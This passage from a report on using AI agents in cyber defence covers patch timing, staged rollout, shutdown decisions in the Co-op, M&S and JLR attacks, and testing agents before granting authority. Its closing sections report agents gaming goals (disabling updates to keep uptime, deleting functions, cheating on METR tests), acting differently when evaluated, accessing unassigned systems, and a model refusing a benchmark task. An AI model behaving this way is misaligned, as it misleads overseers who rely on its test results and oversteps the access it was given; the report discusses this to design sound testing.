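It is uncertain how much AI has raised r. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary by Thailand's national response team, says that attackers now take hours instead of months to exploit flaws. In the CrowdStrike data described earlier, 88% of the exploitation that followed a published demonstration came within 48 hours. Both sources describe how fast attackers exploit the flaws they choose, but not the chance that a particular company will be a victim, and attackers never use most vulnerabilities. A company could run the calculation with several values of r and install the patch immediately wherever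 the higher values are plausible, such as on a gateway open to the internet.

A fixed delay is also risky because r can rise suddenly. If somebody publishes a working attack on day three and the daily chance rises to 1%, each further day of waiting has an expected cost of £20,000, more than three times that of installing a brand-new patch. The wait should therefore end as soon as such an attack appears. Software can watch for one at night, and an AI system could read the technical discussions where it might be mentioned first, but neither would detect an attack that criminals had kept to themselves.

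A temporary firewall rule can make it safer to wait before installing a patch. If the rule reduces r from 0.1% to 0.01%, the lowest expected cost falls from £6,000 to £3,500, and the company has ten days to see whether the patch is faulty. But the rule also has to stop variants of the attack, which many patches fail to do.

AI also increases the risk of failures from installing patches immediately, because it produces more of them. If each patch has a 3% chance of causing a failure, a company that installs 100 immediately should expect three failures and has only about a 5% chance of avoiding any. It makes sense to install quickly on exposed systems and more slowly elsewhere, which is another reason to rank patches accurately.

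The calculation changes if the company's own AI agent wrote the patch. Nobody else is using it, so nobody else will find its faults, and the 3% does not halve every five days. Waiting adds risk without providing any information, so the company has to find the faults itself.

### Staged rollout and the CrowdStrike outage

In a staged rollout, an organisation installs an update on a few machines first and extends it to more only if those keep working properly. The organisation gets evidence from its own systems within hours, whereas waiting to see how the update works for other users might take days. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 showed how much damage a vendor can cause by skipping a staged rollout.

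CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company occasionally updates the program itself, but it also sends out small files that describe new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the outage.

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a new type of detection rule with 21 fields. The code that supplied data to the rules filled only 20 of them.
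2. Nobody noticed, because every test rule and every early live rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that looked for something specific in field 21. A program that checks new rules approved it, because that program also expected 21 values.
4. The software on customers' machines tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its data, and crashed Windows.

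A faulty CrowdStrike configuration file was available for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. A patch that reaches every machine at once can fail in the same way, although this file was not a patch and no AI agent had decided to send it.

CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, and its checking program was built on the same wrong assumption about the number of values, so more tests of that kind would not have helped. Running the file on a few real machines would probably have exposed the fault quickly, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of notification. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 0.1% of the affected devices, about 8,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

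Before the outage, CrowdStrike released updates to the program itself in stages, starting with its own computers, but did not do this for detection files, according to its preliminary review (CrowdStrike, 2024). Cloudflare similarly released software gradually but sent settings everywhere at once. Since the outage, new CrowdStrike detection rules have had to pass a small trial and then go out to increasingly large groups, with a pause after each to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

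Even a short staged rollout can be worth more than days of waiting. Suppose the company installs the patch from the earlier example, with r at 0.1%, in stages over four hours, and this prevents 90% of the damage from a faulty patch. The expected failure cost falls from £6,000 to £600, and the four hours of extra exposure cost about £330, for a total of about £930. If r rose to 1% a day, as it might after an attack is published, the total would be about £3,900, which is still less than £6,000. So "install at once" should normally mean starting the rollout at once, unless an attack is already under way.

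The first group of machines patched has to resemble the rest of the organisation's machines. A fault that crashes every machine will show up in any group, but one that affects 1 machine in 500 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 50 chosen at random. Adding one machine of each important type, such as the payroll computers and the oldest laptops, is more effective than just making the group larger. A company may have only one remote-access gateway in use. If it keeps a spare, it can patch the spare first, move a few users to it, and then patch the main gateway.

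Ordinary software can run most of this process. It can widen the rollout if machines keep running and staff can still log on, and stop it otherwise. It must count a machine that stops reporting as a failure, because a crashed machine sends no error reports. An AI agent could choose the first group and investigate unusual errors, but it should not be able to skip a stage or relax the health checks. If the agent is judged mainly on uptime, somebody should check that it isn't postponing patches.

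Some problems will get through every stage. A fault in a month-end accounting job will not appear within four hours, so the company needs a way to remove the patch later. Health checks also don't show whether the patch closed the vulnerability. A machine with an incomplete patch runs normally and appears as "patched" in the company's records, which may move the flaw to the bottom of the list. Before accepting that status, the company should try the known attack and several variants on a patched test machine.

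## Letting AI shut systems down

An organisation can test a patch on a few machines before installing it on the rest, but it can rarely test a shutdown this way, because everyone who depends on a service loses it at the same moment. The harm grows with each hour the service is down, and restarting it can take longer than the attack would have lasted.

There is also little experience of AI making this decision. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, July 2026) describes defence systems that choose their own responses without a person's approval as largely conceptual or at an early stage. The best evidence on large shutdowns comes from cases where people ordered them.

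### Four kinds of shutdown

The word "shutdown" covers actions with very different consequences. The last column of the table extends the grades proposed earlier.

| Shutdown | What a mistake stops | What restarting involves | Most authority for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable an account | One person, and any program that logs on with the account | Restoring the account, in minutes | Act unless stopped |
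| Stop one service, such as online ordering | Everyone who uses the service | Repairing half-finished orders and checking data, often for hours | Act after approval |
| Cut a site off the network | Everyone at the site, and other sites that rely on it | Checking machines before reconnecting them, often for days | Act after approval |
| Halt a physical process | Production, and sometimes heating, cooling or ventilation | Inspecting equipment and starting it in the right order, for days or even months | Never act |

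A small shutdown can cause a larger one. If the agent disables an account that the warehouse software uses to log on, the warehouse stops. Stopping an office server may also halt a production line that gets its job list from that server. The organisation should trace these connections beforehand and grade each shutdown by how far its effects could spread.

### What a shutdown costs when the attack is real

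Isolating a laptop costs little when the alarm is real, since nobody should be using an infected machine anyway. A shutdown costs much the same whether or not there is an attack. If C is the cost of the shutdown, L the loss it would avert and p the probability that the attack is real, then shutting down is better than doing nothing when

p > C/L

Suppose a shutdown costs £20,000 an hour and would avert a £2m loss. If restarting takes 25 hours, the shutdown costs at least £500,000, even if staff discover a mistake at once, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the attack is real (p) is above 25%. If restarting takes 75 hours, p must be above 75%. At 100 hours the shutdown costs as much as the attack, so no evidence could justify it. If the AI can ask a person first, the threshold for acting alone may be higher but can't be lower.

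The hourly cost of a shutdown also tends to rise the longer it lasts. If a warehouse stops for an hour, some deliveries are late. After several days the shops it supplies run short, and after several weeks its suppliers may run out of money. An estimate of the total cost based on the first hour will therefore be too low.

### Co-op, Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover

Three British companies shut down their own systems during attacks in 2025. Co-op described its decisions to MPs that July, in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On Friday 25 April, criminals impersonated an employee, persuaded Co-op to reset the employee's account, and began misusing it about an hour later. Co-op's software restricted the account automatically and alerted staff within minutes. Staff spent the next day locking more accounts and had cut off remote access by Sunday.

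The following Thursday, the staff found software inside the network trying to reach the attackers' website, a common step before ransomware arrives. Co-op's defences blocked the hostile addresses on their blocklist, but the staff were watching 4,000 website contacts a minute and the list might not have been complete. Rob Elsey, who runs Co-op's technology, and his team therefore stopped all communication in that zone of the network. A colleague testified that they did this on Friday 2 May.

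The intruders had reached several of the main controllers, so the team kept the zone cut off for about a week while it rebuilt roughly 40 key systems. Service returned after around 14 days. Shops, card payments and the online business were on other parts of the network and kept running, but the warehouses went back to manual processes and the legal services business stopped taking new work.

The hackers confirmed to the BBC, in *'They yanked their own plug'*, that Co-op had taken its systems offline before they could run ransomware. They also claimed they had spent "a while" in the network before Co-op found them, which fits poorly with Co-op's timeline unless they meant the days before the zone was cut off. The shutdown could not recover data they had already copied. According to ThaiCERT's *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses* (2025), they took the data of up to 6.5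 million members, and Co-op lost about £206m in revenue.

Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks and Spencer (M&S), told the same sub-committee that the intruders got in on 17 April and the company noticed them on the afternoon of the 19th. M&S also shut down systems to protect itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S Chair Details Ransomware Attack* reports that it had to shut down large parts of its systems because their mixture of old and new was hard to divide. Online shopping stopped for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025).

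Norman told the MPs that each week without online sales cost about £10m in profit, and that M&S expected to lose £300m in total before insurance and other recoveries. The closed website accounts for at most £70m of that loss, less than a quarter. A company that estimates the cost of a shutdown from its most visible service may leave out most of the cost.

Jaguar Land Rover said it took immediate action against its attackers by "proactively shutting down our systems", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber attackers damage Jaguar Land Rover production*. Production stopped for five weeks from 1 September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that estimates the cost of cyber attacks, did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). It estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9bn, and Retail Systems' *Jaguar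 Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* gives a range of £1.6bn to £2.1bn.

| | Co-op | M&S | JLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon it noticed | Within minutes of the first misuse | Two days after entry | Not stated |
| What it shut down | Remote access, then one network zone | Large parts of its systems | Its systems worldwide |
| Main disruption | About two weeks, with some shortages for longer | Nearly seven weeks without online sales | Five weeks without production |
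| Estimated cost | £206m of its revenue | £300m of its profit | £1.9bn to the UK economy |

The three costs measure different things, so their ratios are meaningless. JLR's figure includes losses at more than 5,000 other organisations. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion* reports that the shutdown threatened to bankrupt suppliers. The government guaranteed a £1.5bn loan to support them. A company that counts only its own losses in C will shut systems down too readily.

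### How far the cases support shutting down early

Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force told the BBC that Co-op seemed to have made a good call by accepting a short disruption to avoid a longer one. That is plausible, but the comparison with M&S doesn't prove it. M&S also shut systems down. MPs asked Norman when it had closed its site, and he instead gave the date it had informed the authorities. Co-op may have recovered sooner because it noticed the intruders sooner, had a better-divided network, or acted before the ransomware ran.

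Customer spending data support the same conclusion but don't prove it. Average daily spending fell by 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed, and by 11% at Co-op in the first 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. M&S depends much more on online clothing sales, so it would probably have lost more from the same decision.

The JLR case is the strongest evidence against a general rule of shutting down early. JLR says it shut down its systems immediately, yet the attack on it was by far the most expensive of the three. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss came from the intruders and how much from the shutdown, or what the ransom gang would have done if the systems had stayed on. Together, the three cases support detecting intruders early and being able to cut off one part of the network, but they offer little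 support for switching everything off at the first alarm.

Co-op's timeline also suggests how to divide the work between software and people. The software restricted one account within minutes, and people decided to cut off a whole zone about six days later. An approval that took ten minutes would have made little difference over those six days. It might have mattered once the malicious software was contacting outside addresses, because 4,000 contacts a minute adds up to 40,000 in ten minutes. If 1 in 100,000 had gone to a hostile address missing from the blocklist, the chance of at least one getting through would have been about one in three. A company could reasonably let software pause one zone's outside traffic for a few minutes while it wakes a manager, and leave a week-long closure to people.

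### Processes that are dangerous to switch off

An office computer is in a safe state when it is off, meaning it can't injure anyone or damage anything. Many industrial processes have a safe state other than "off". An aluminium smelter passes a large electric current through rows of cells of molten material at about 960°C, and the current also keeps the cells hot. The smelter can usually tolerate a short interruption, but after several hours without power, the contents of the cells begin to freeze, and workers may need months to dig them out and restart the whole line.

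If an AI agent found intruders on a smelter's control network and switched off the power, it could do more damage than the intruders had planned. A better response would be to disconnect the plant from the office and the internet, leave the local controllers running, and have operators watch instruments that don't depend on the network. This works only if the controllers are still trustworthy, which the plant's engineers have to judge.

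The safe state can also depend on how long the stop lasts and what the plant is doing. Engineers should write down the safe state for each process, because an agent trained on office networks would probably always treat disconnecting or stopping a machine as the cautious choice.

### Safety systems that already shut plants down

Industrial plants have long let machines shut them down without human approval. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, a small controller and a device such as a valve. If the pressure in a vessel passes 40 bar, for example, the controller closes the valve that feeds it. Engineers call this a trip. They keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controls so that one fault can't disable both.

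The logic is simple enough for engineers to work out what it will do with every combination of inputs. An international standard, IEC 61508, limits how often such systems may fail. At the third of its four levels, a system that acts only in emergencies must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Staff also test the equipment regularly, since a valve that hasn't moved for years may stick.

Sensors can fail, so important automatic shutdowns often depend on a vote among several sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger.

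| Arrangement | Chance of an unnecessary trip | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three sensors reduce both kinds of error only if they fail independently. If 5% of their failures come from a shared cause, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three, that cause adds 0.05 percentage points to each error rate. This is more than the total error rate under the voting arrangement when all failures are independent. Engineers therefore use different types of sensor or place them at different points.

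Unnecessary trips matter because a sudden stop strains equipment, restarting has its own dangers, and operators may bypass a system that keeps interrupting them. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, requires designers to specify, for each safety function, the highest acceptable rate of unnecessary trips. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a reactor's unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year, and supervises the plant more closely if there are more than three.

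An organisation can give an AI system some of these properties from outside, by putting the final command in separate, simple code and counting every unnecessary shutdown. But it can't make a large language model simple enough to check against every possible input. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same evidence may produce different answers. Three copies of one model voting on a shutdown would be like three sensors on the same blocked pipe, because their shared training makes them likely to make the same mistakes.

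A shutdown model's failure rate is also harder to predict than a pressure sensor's. The sensor measures a physical quantity with a known limit, but no single measurement shows that an intruder has taken control of a network. Intruders change their methods to avoid detection, so a model that was wrong once in 1,000 past incidents might do much worse against the next attacker.

### What governments advise for operational technology

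In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. It also says that people remain responsible for physical safety.

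The agencies' advice on control is less strict. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and to be careful where AI acts directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. The plant should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and its owners should set the performance level that triggers the switch. The agencies also want staff to practise manual skills and to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

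CISA and the ACSC prefer that plants send data to an AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's systems. An agent connected this way can recommend a shutdown but can't order one, which is a stronger guarantee than instructing it to wait for approval.

The principles don't rule out every automated defence. Their examples include autonomous defence of both office and industrial systems, which business networks may run, and simple predictive models in local controllers that help maintain a safe state. Under them, some conventional safety instrumented systems also count as AI, though not as machine learning. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that "AI" already shuts plants down, and a buyer should ask whether the vendor means a fixed pressure limit or a language model. The principles are voluntary, and several security vendors contributed to them, including Darktrace and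 Palo Alto Networks.

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that a power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, and that no operator can approve anything that fast. But in their own example, the AI system may isolate parts of the computer network and block traffic, while a person must authorise any change to the protective relays' logic or any operation of physical switches. Relays with fixed settings already disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, so, as with playbooks, a fast response doesn't need an agent to choose it.

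### Preparing a smaller shutdown

During an attack, an organisation must choose between leaving everything on and turning everything off unless it has prepared an option in between. Suppose a full shutdown costs £1m and prevents an entire £4m loss. It is worthwhile under the rule above when p is above 25%. Suppose cutting off one zone instead costs £100,000 and prevents £3m of the loss. That is worthwhile when p is above about 3%, and the full shutdown is better only when p is above 90%. For most alarms, the smaller option is safer and available sooner.

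The organisation has to divide the network before an attack and test that each part works without the others. This can be expensive. Norman told MPs that a retailer can't completely separate its systems, since even stocking a shop requires many of them to exchange data. An organisation can usually start with the services that must keep running, such as card payments, and check what else they need.

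Running in a reduced mode limits the disruption further. If the ordering system is down, a retailer can repeat last week's deliveries to each shop instead of calculating new ones. A water company's operators might run pumps by hand at a fixed rate. Co-op had paper procedures, but its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, told MPs that what matters is how often staff test them. M&S advised others to make sure they could run on pen and paper, but Elsey at Co-op thought that unsustainable and favoured a separate backup system for the most important services.

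Business managers should agree the conditions for each shutdown in advance, because security staff may not know what an hour without the warehouse costs. A written condition might let the duty manager cut off the warehouse zone, while keeping card payments running, if files are being encrypted in two departments. A director would then have to review the decision within four hours. The condition should also cover what happens if the duty manager doesn't answer. Co-op's board had rehearsed this kind of attack, and Kendal-Ward said the most useful part of the preparation was settling how people would make decisions under pressure.

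Requiring two independent triggers before software can shut a system down makes a mistaken shutdown much less likely. One trigger could be the AI agent's conclusion that an attack is under way, and the other a fixed rule that fires when somebody encrypts decoy files that no employee has reason to open. If the agent raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100 and the rule on 1 day in 200, both would do so on the same day about once in 55 years. But if both rely on the same faulty log server, simultaneous false alarms could be far more frequent.

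Requiring both triggers also means missing more attacks. If each independently fires in 90% of attacks, both fire in only 81%. The organisation can miss fewer attacks by letting either trigger wake a manager and requiring both only for a shutdown without approval.

### Rehearsing the restart

Norman told MPs that people wrongly imagine a company can change a fuse and turn the lights back on. When M&S began to restore its systems, it banned remote working and required everyone working on them to be inside a protected data centre. This was slower than using contractors around the world, but it gave the intruders fewer ways back in. The NCSC's guidance on highly disruptive cyber incidents divides recovery into immediate activities, recovery while investigations continue, and rebuilding.

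A firewall rule or a short pause in one zone's traffic can expire automatically, but a stopped database or production line shouldn't restart on a timer. The database may hold half-finished orders, someone may be working inside the production machinery, and reconnecting an infected server could start the ransomware that the shutdown kept from running. An AI agent can help by comparing each server with a clean copy and listing what still needs checking, but a person who knows the service should decide when it restarts.

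Staff also have to rebuild systems in the right order, starting with the servers that check passwords, because most services need them. The organisation should keep a printed copy of the recovery plan, along with the phone numbers of the people it names, because nobody can read a plan stored on a file server that needs a working log-on when everything is off.

A rehearsal shows whether all this works and measures the restart time used in the calculation. In the earlier example, where downtime costs £20,000 an hour and a shutdown would avert a £2m loss, a manager who expects a ten-hour restart would shut down at any probability above 10%. If the restart takes 30 hours in the rehearsal, the threshold should be 30%.

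## Testing the system before giving it authority

The thresholds calculated earlier depend on how often the system is wrong, and an organisation has to measure that on its own network before it lets the system act. A company that wants an AI agent to isolate laptops without approval can test it in five stages: replay past incidents, run the agent in a simulated network, let it watch live data without acting, let it act on a few low-risk machines, and widen its authority. The risk rises at each stage, so the early tests should catch the worst faults while little is at risk. The company should also write down beforehand which results would stop the process, because a team that has spent months on a project will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

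### Replaying past incidents

A company can test the agent by giving it the alerts and logs from an old incident, up to the moment when somebody had to decide, and comparing its decision with what investigators later found. The test needs to include many harmless alerts to measure false alarms. Running each case several times shows whether the agent gives the same answer to the same evidence.

Recorded logs don't change in response to the agent's actions, so replay can't show what isolating the laptop would have done. Replay also covers only the intrusions that somebody noticed. If the team adjusts the agent's prompt until it handles the old incidents well, those incidents no longer show how well it would handle new ones, so the team should keep some back for a final check. The process should stop here if the agent misses attacks that the company's existing playbooks catch.

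Recent benchmarks work in much the same way, and their results are a reason not to skip this stage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents decide whether to close each of 1,247 alerts or pass it to an analyst. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest did best, but still closed 40.4% of the 225 alerts that came from attacks.

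Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong.

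Tsegai and colleagues then built a design in which a second agent challenges the proposed verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, a third decides, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But 220 of the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so the 3.1% mainly measures how well the design recognises scans. The other five included two in which the attacker was gaining administrator rights. The design missed four of these five, though five alerts are too few to support a conclusion.

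The agents in that study only had to sort alerts. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten cloud servers, saved copies of the disks, and asked 23 models to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. Most of the attackers' actions had left traces on the disk without triggering an alert. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and fixed everything on any of the servers. The plans usually began correctly, for instance by stopping a malicious program, but often left out later steps such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the server's normal service still worked.

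Nobody carried out the plans, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a repair would have broken something. Three AI models did the marking, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was also being tested. That model refused to work on one of the ten attacks, and Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. If the refusal counted as zero, its detection score would fall to 71.1%, below those of seven other models. A company should count refusals as failures in its own tests, because an attack continues even if the agent refuses to investigate it.

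### Running the agent in a simulated network

Staff can let the agent act in a simulated network. They build a copy of part of the company's network from virtual machines and release ransomware in it. They then check whether the agent isolates the infected laptop, what else stops working, and how the agent reacts to the effects of its own mistakes.

A simulated copy of the network contains only what its builders knew about. If nobody remembered the finance server's quarterly file transfer, the simulation won't show the agent blocking it. The trained defenders that Rice and colleagues tested did far worse when the simulated attacker's preferences changed, so staff should vary the attacker's speed, aims and starting point. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies also suggest chaos testing, or deliberately breaking parts of the system during a trial. The process should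 stop if the agent interrupts an essential service or performs much worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data and software records the actions it would have taken, but the agent has no permission to carry them out. Analysts handle every alert as usual. They shouldn't see the agent's proposals until they have made their own decisions, or they may defer to the agent.

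This stage is the first to show how many false alarms the agent raises on the company's own network, where attacks are rare. It also provides the past outcomes needed to correct the agent's probability estimates. Suppose the agent proposes isolating 40 laptops in a month and investigators find that 12 of them posed no threat. That 30% error rate is far above the 2% the company might accept, so the trial should stop until someone finds the cause. The trial should also stop if the agent proposes isolating a machine on the never-block list, even once.

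Investigators should check the cases in which the agent and the analysts disagreed, and also a sample of those in which they agreed, since both can be wrong. Only the agent's first decision in each incident is a fair test, because once an analyst has acted, for example by isolating a laptop, the data the agent sees reflect the analyst's choice.

Shadow mode can't show what effects the agent's actions would have had, but staff can learn some of them by asking the people who would have been affected. If the agent would have isolated a laptop at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, for example, its owner may remember that she was running the payroll then, which the isolation could have interrupted.

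### Acting on a few machines, then widening

For its first live actions, the agent might have authority to isolate any of 50 laptops in the IT department, up to three a day, with a person checking each isolation within the hour. The laptops' owners know about the trial and can tell colleagues quickly if something goes wrong. This stage tests whether the isolation command works with the agent's actual permissions and whether staff can release a laptop afterwards. A failed release should end the trial, because isolating a laptop was given a low grade on the assumption that the team can reverse it.

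A test on fifty laptops may produce no alarms for months, so staff can run drills, such as harmlessly imitating the copying of a password hash. IT staff also run administrative tools that would look suspicious on other employees' laptops, so testing on their laptops gives little evidence of how the agent would treat those in the sales department.

The company should therefore add one department or type of machine at a time and test any new kind of action in shadow mode first. The agencies' guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's authority. If the error rate on the newly added machines exceeds the limit, the agent should lose its authority there until staff can explain why.

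### How many clean trials are enough

An agent that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them later. If its true error rate is e, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a mistake is (1−e)^n. That chance is about 5% when e is 3/n, and lower when e is higher, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a test with no mistakes.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the error rate | Time needed at 20 isolations a week |
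|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Under two weeks |
| 150 | 2% | About two months |
| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly three years |

A company that would tolerate 2% of isolations being wrong can collect enough evidence in a couple of months. Showing that the error rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and even at 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month will make about ten mistakes each month. Only actions the agent took or proposed count as trials, so a vendor that reports a million events without a wrong action may have tested very few actions.

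Published tests are sometimes far too small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an agent that sorted six invented alerts without a mistake, while a set of fixed rules caught only 75% of the attacks. With six alerts, that has to mean three attacks out of four, so the whole difference was one alert. Catching four attacks out of four is consistent with missing up to 53% of them in the long run. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

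One mistake need not end the test, but the company would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1% claim, or 6,300 after two mistakes. It shouldn't restart the count after each mistake until the agent passes. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. If a faulty detection update makes the agent isolate 300 laptops in an afternoon, that is closer to one mistake than to 300. Correct decisions can be linked in the same way. The 126 alerts for one type of scan in the study by Tsegai and colleagues came from a single attack campaign, so recognising all of them would be much weaker evidence than recognising 126 separate intrusions.

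The more steps a task has, the more reliable each step must be. If an agent's plan has 20 steps, each 99% reliable, and any failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds only 82% of the time. For it to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be 99.95% reliable. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors will do better, which is a good reason to plant errors in the simulated network and see whether the agent finds them.

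### Why ordinary days say little about a crisis

Severe attacks are too rare to provide enough trials. Suppose a company suffers one serious intrusion every two years and the agent handles all of them correctly for ten years. Those five successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Simulated attacks provide more trials, but they only cover attacks that somebody thought of.

Thousands of correct decisions on quiet days don't show how the agent will perform in a serious attack, because the upper limit a test puts on the error rate applies only to cases like those in the test. During a serious attack, hundreds of alerts may arrive at once, the intruder may have deleted some of the logs, and staff may be changing passwords and firewall rules in ways that look hostile. All of these make the agent's evidence worse when its decisions matter most. Several can also happen together,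 so one mistake is likely to come with others.

The company can reproduce some crisis conditions by switching off a log server during a simulated attack, multiplying the number of alerts by ten, or having technicians make emergency changes without telling the agent. These tests don't give a precise error rate for a real crisis, but an agent that isolates its own company's technicians in a drill isn't ready for a real crisis. If the agent passes only under normal conditions, the company can limit its authority to those conditions and switch to fixed playbooks when a log source fails or alerts exceed a set number.

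### What current measurements show about consistency

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures on how reliability falls as work gets harder. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task each model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. In May 2026, METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% chance of success. At an 80% chance, it was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026).

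The two figures differ by a factor of about five because success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so a higher success rate means settling for shorter tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, and in METR (2026), an analysis from March, the formula for the 80% figure is:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With the Mythos figures, β is about 0.85, and extending the same curve to 99% success gives a task length of about four minutes. This is a rough estimate. METR publishes no 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR also found that other reasonable curves could double the 80% figures of recent models. Still, a model that completes day-long tasks half the time may be dependable only on very short ones.

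An agent's failures also tend to cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Running one incident 100 times therefore shows whether the agent handles that incident consistently, but it doesn't replace testing on 100 different incidents. Letting the agent try again won't help with the incidents it always gets wrong.

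None of these figures measures how well a model responds to a live attack. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that software can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and in incident response it is often unclear whether an action was right.

METR has also published new results since the May figures, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

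Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in everyday work. OpenAI's figures for its own staff give him some support. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Across all task lengths, success ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them. Success varied so much between tasks at one company that good results on isolating laptops are no reason to trust an agent with firewall rules.

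### Behaviour that tests can miss

An agent can meet its stated goal in a harmful way. The agencies' guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. This agent would score very well on a test that measured only uptime. Similarly, some coding agents stopped a program from crashing by deleting one of its functions.

Current models do look for such shortcuts. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts, so its reviewers had to examine how the model reached its answers.

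An agent's final success doesn't show whether it used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its assignment, as Nie and colleagues point out. After each trial, a company should therefore use ordinary software to compare the state of every machine with its state beforehand and report any changes, such as a disabled update service or a missing log. It should also pair each performance target with a second measure that would get worse if the agent cheated. For example, it can track uptime alongside the age of the oldest missing patch, and the number of alerts closed alongside the share of closures that a person later finds correct.

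The agencies also warn that an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. It can easily recognise a simulated network if every machine has a name like "test-04" and there is no email traffic. Even in shadow mode, it may notice that its commands have no effect. The company can make the simulation more realistic, run unannounced drills on the live network, and compare the agent's decisions on similar cases in each setting. If the decisions differ greatly, the company should stop the process. Similar decisions don't prove that the agent behaves the same way everywhere, so the limits on its actions have to hold even if the test results were misleading.

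Agents sometimes access systems they weren't assigned, so a test should include machines that the agent has no permission to access and should end if the agent tries to access one.

### When to test again

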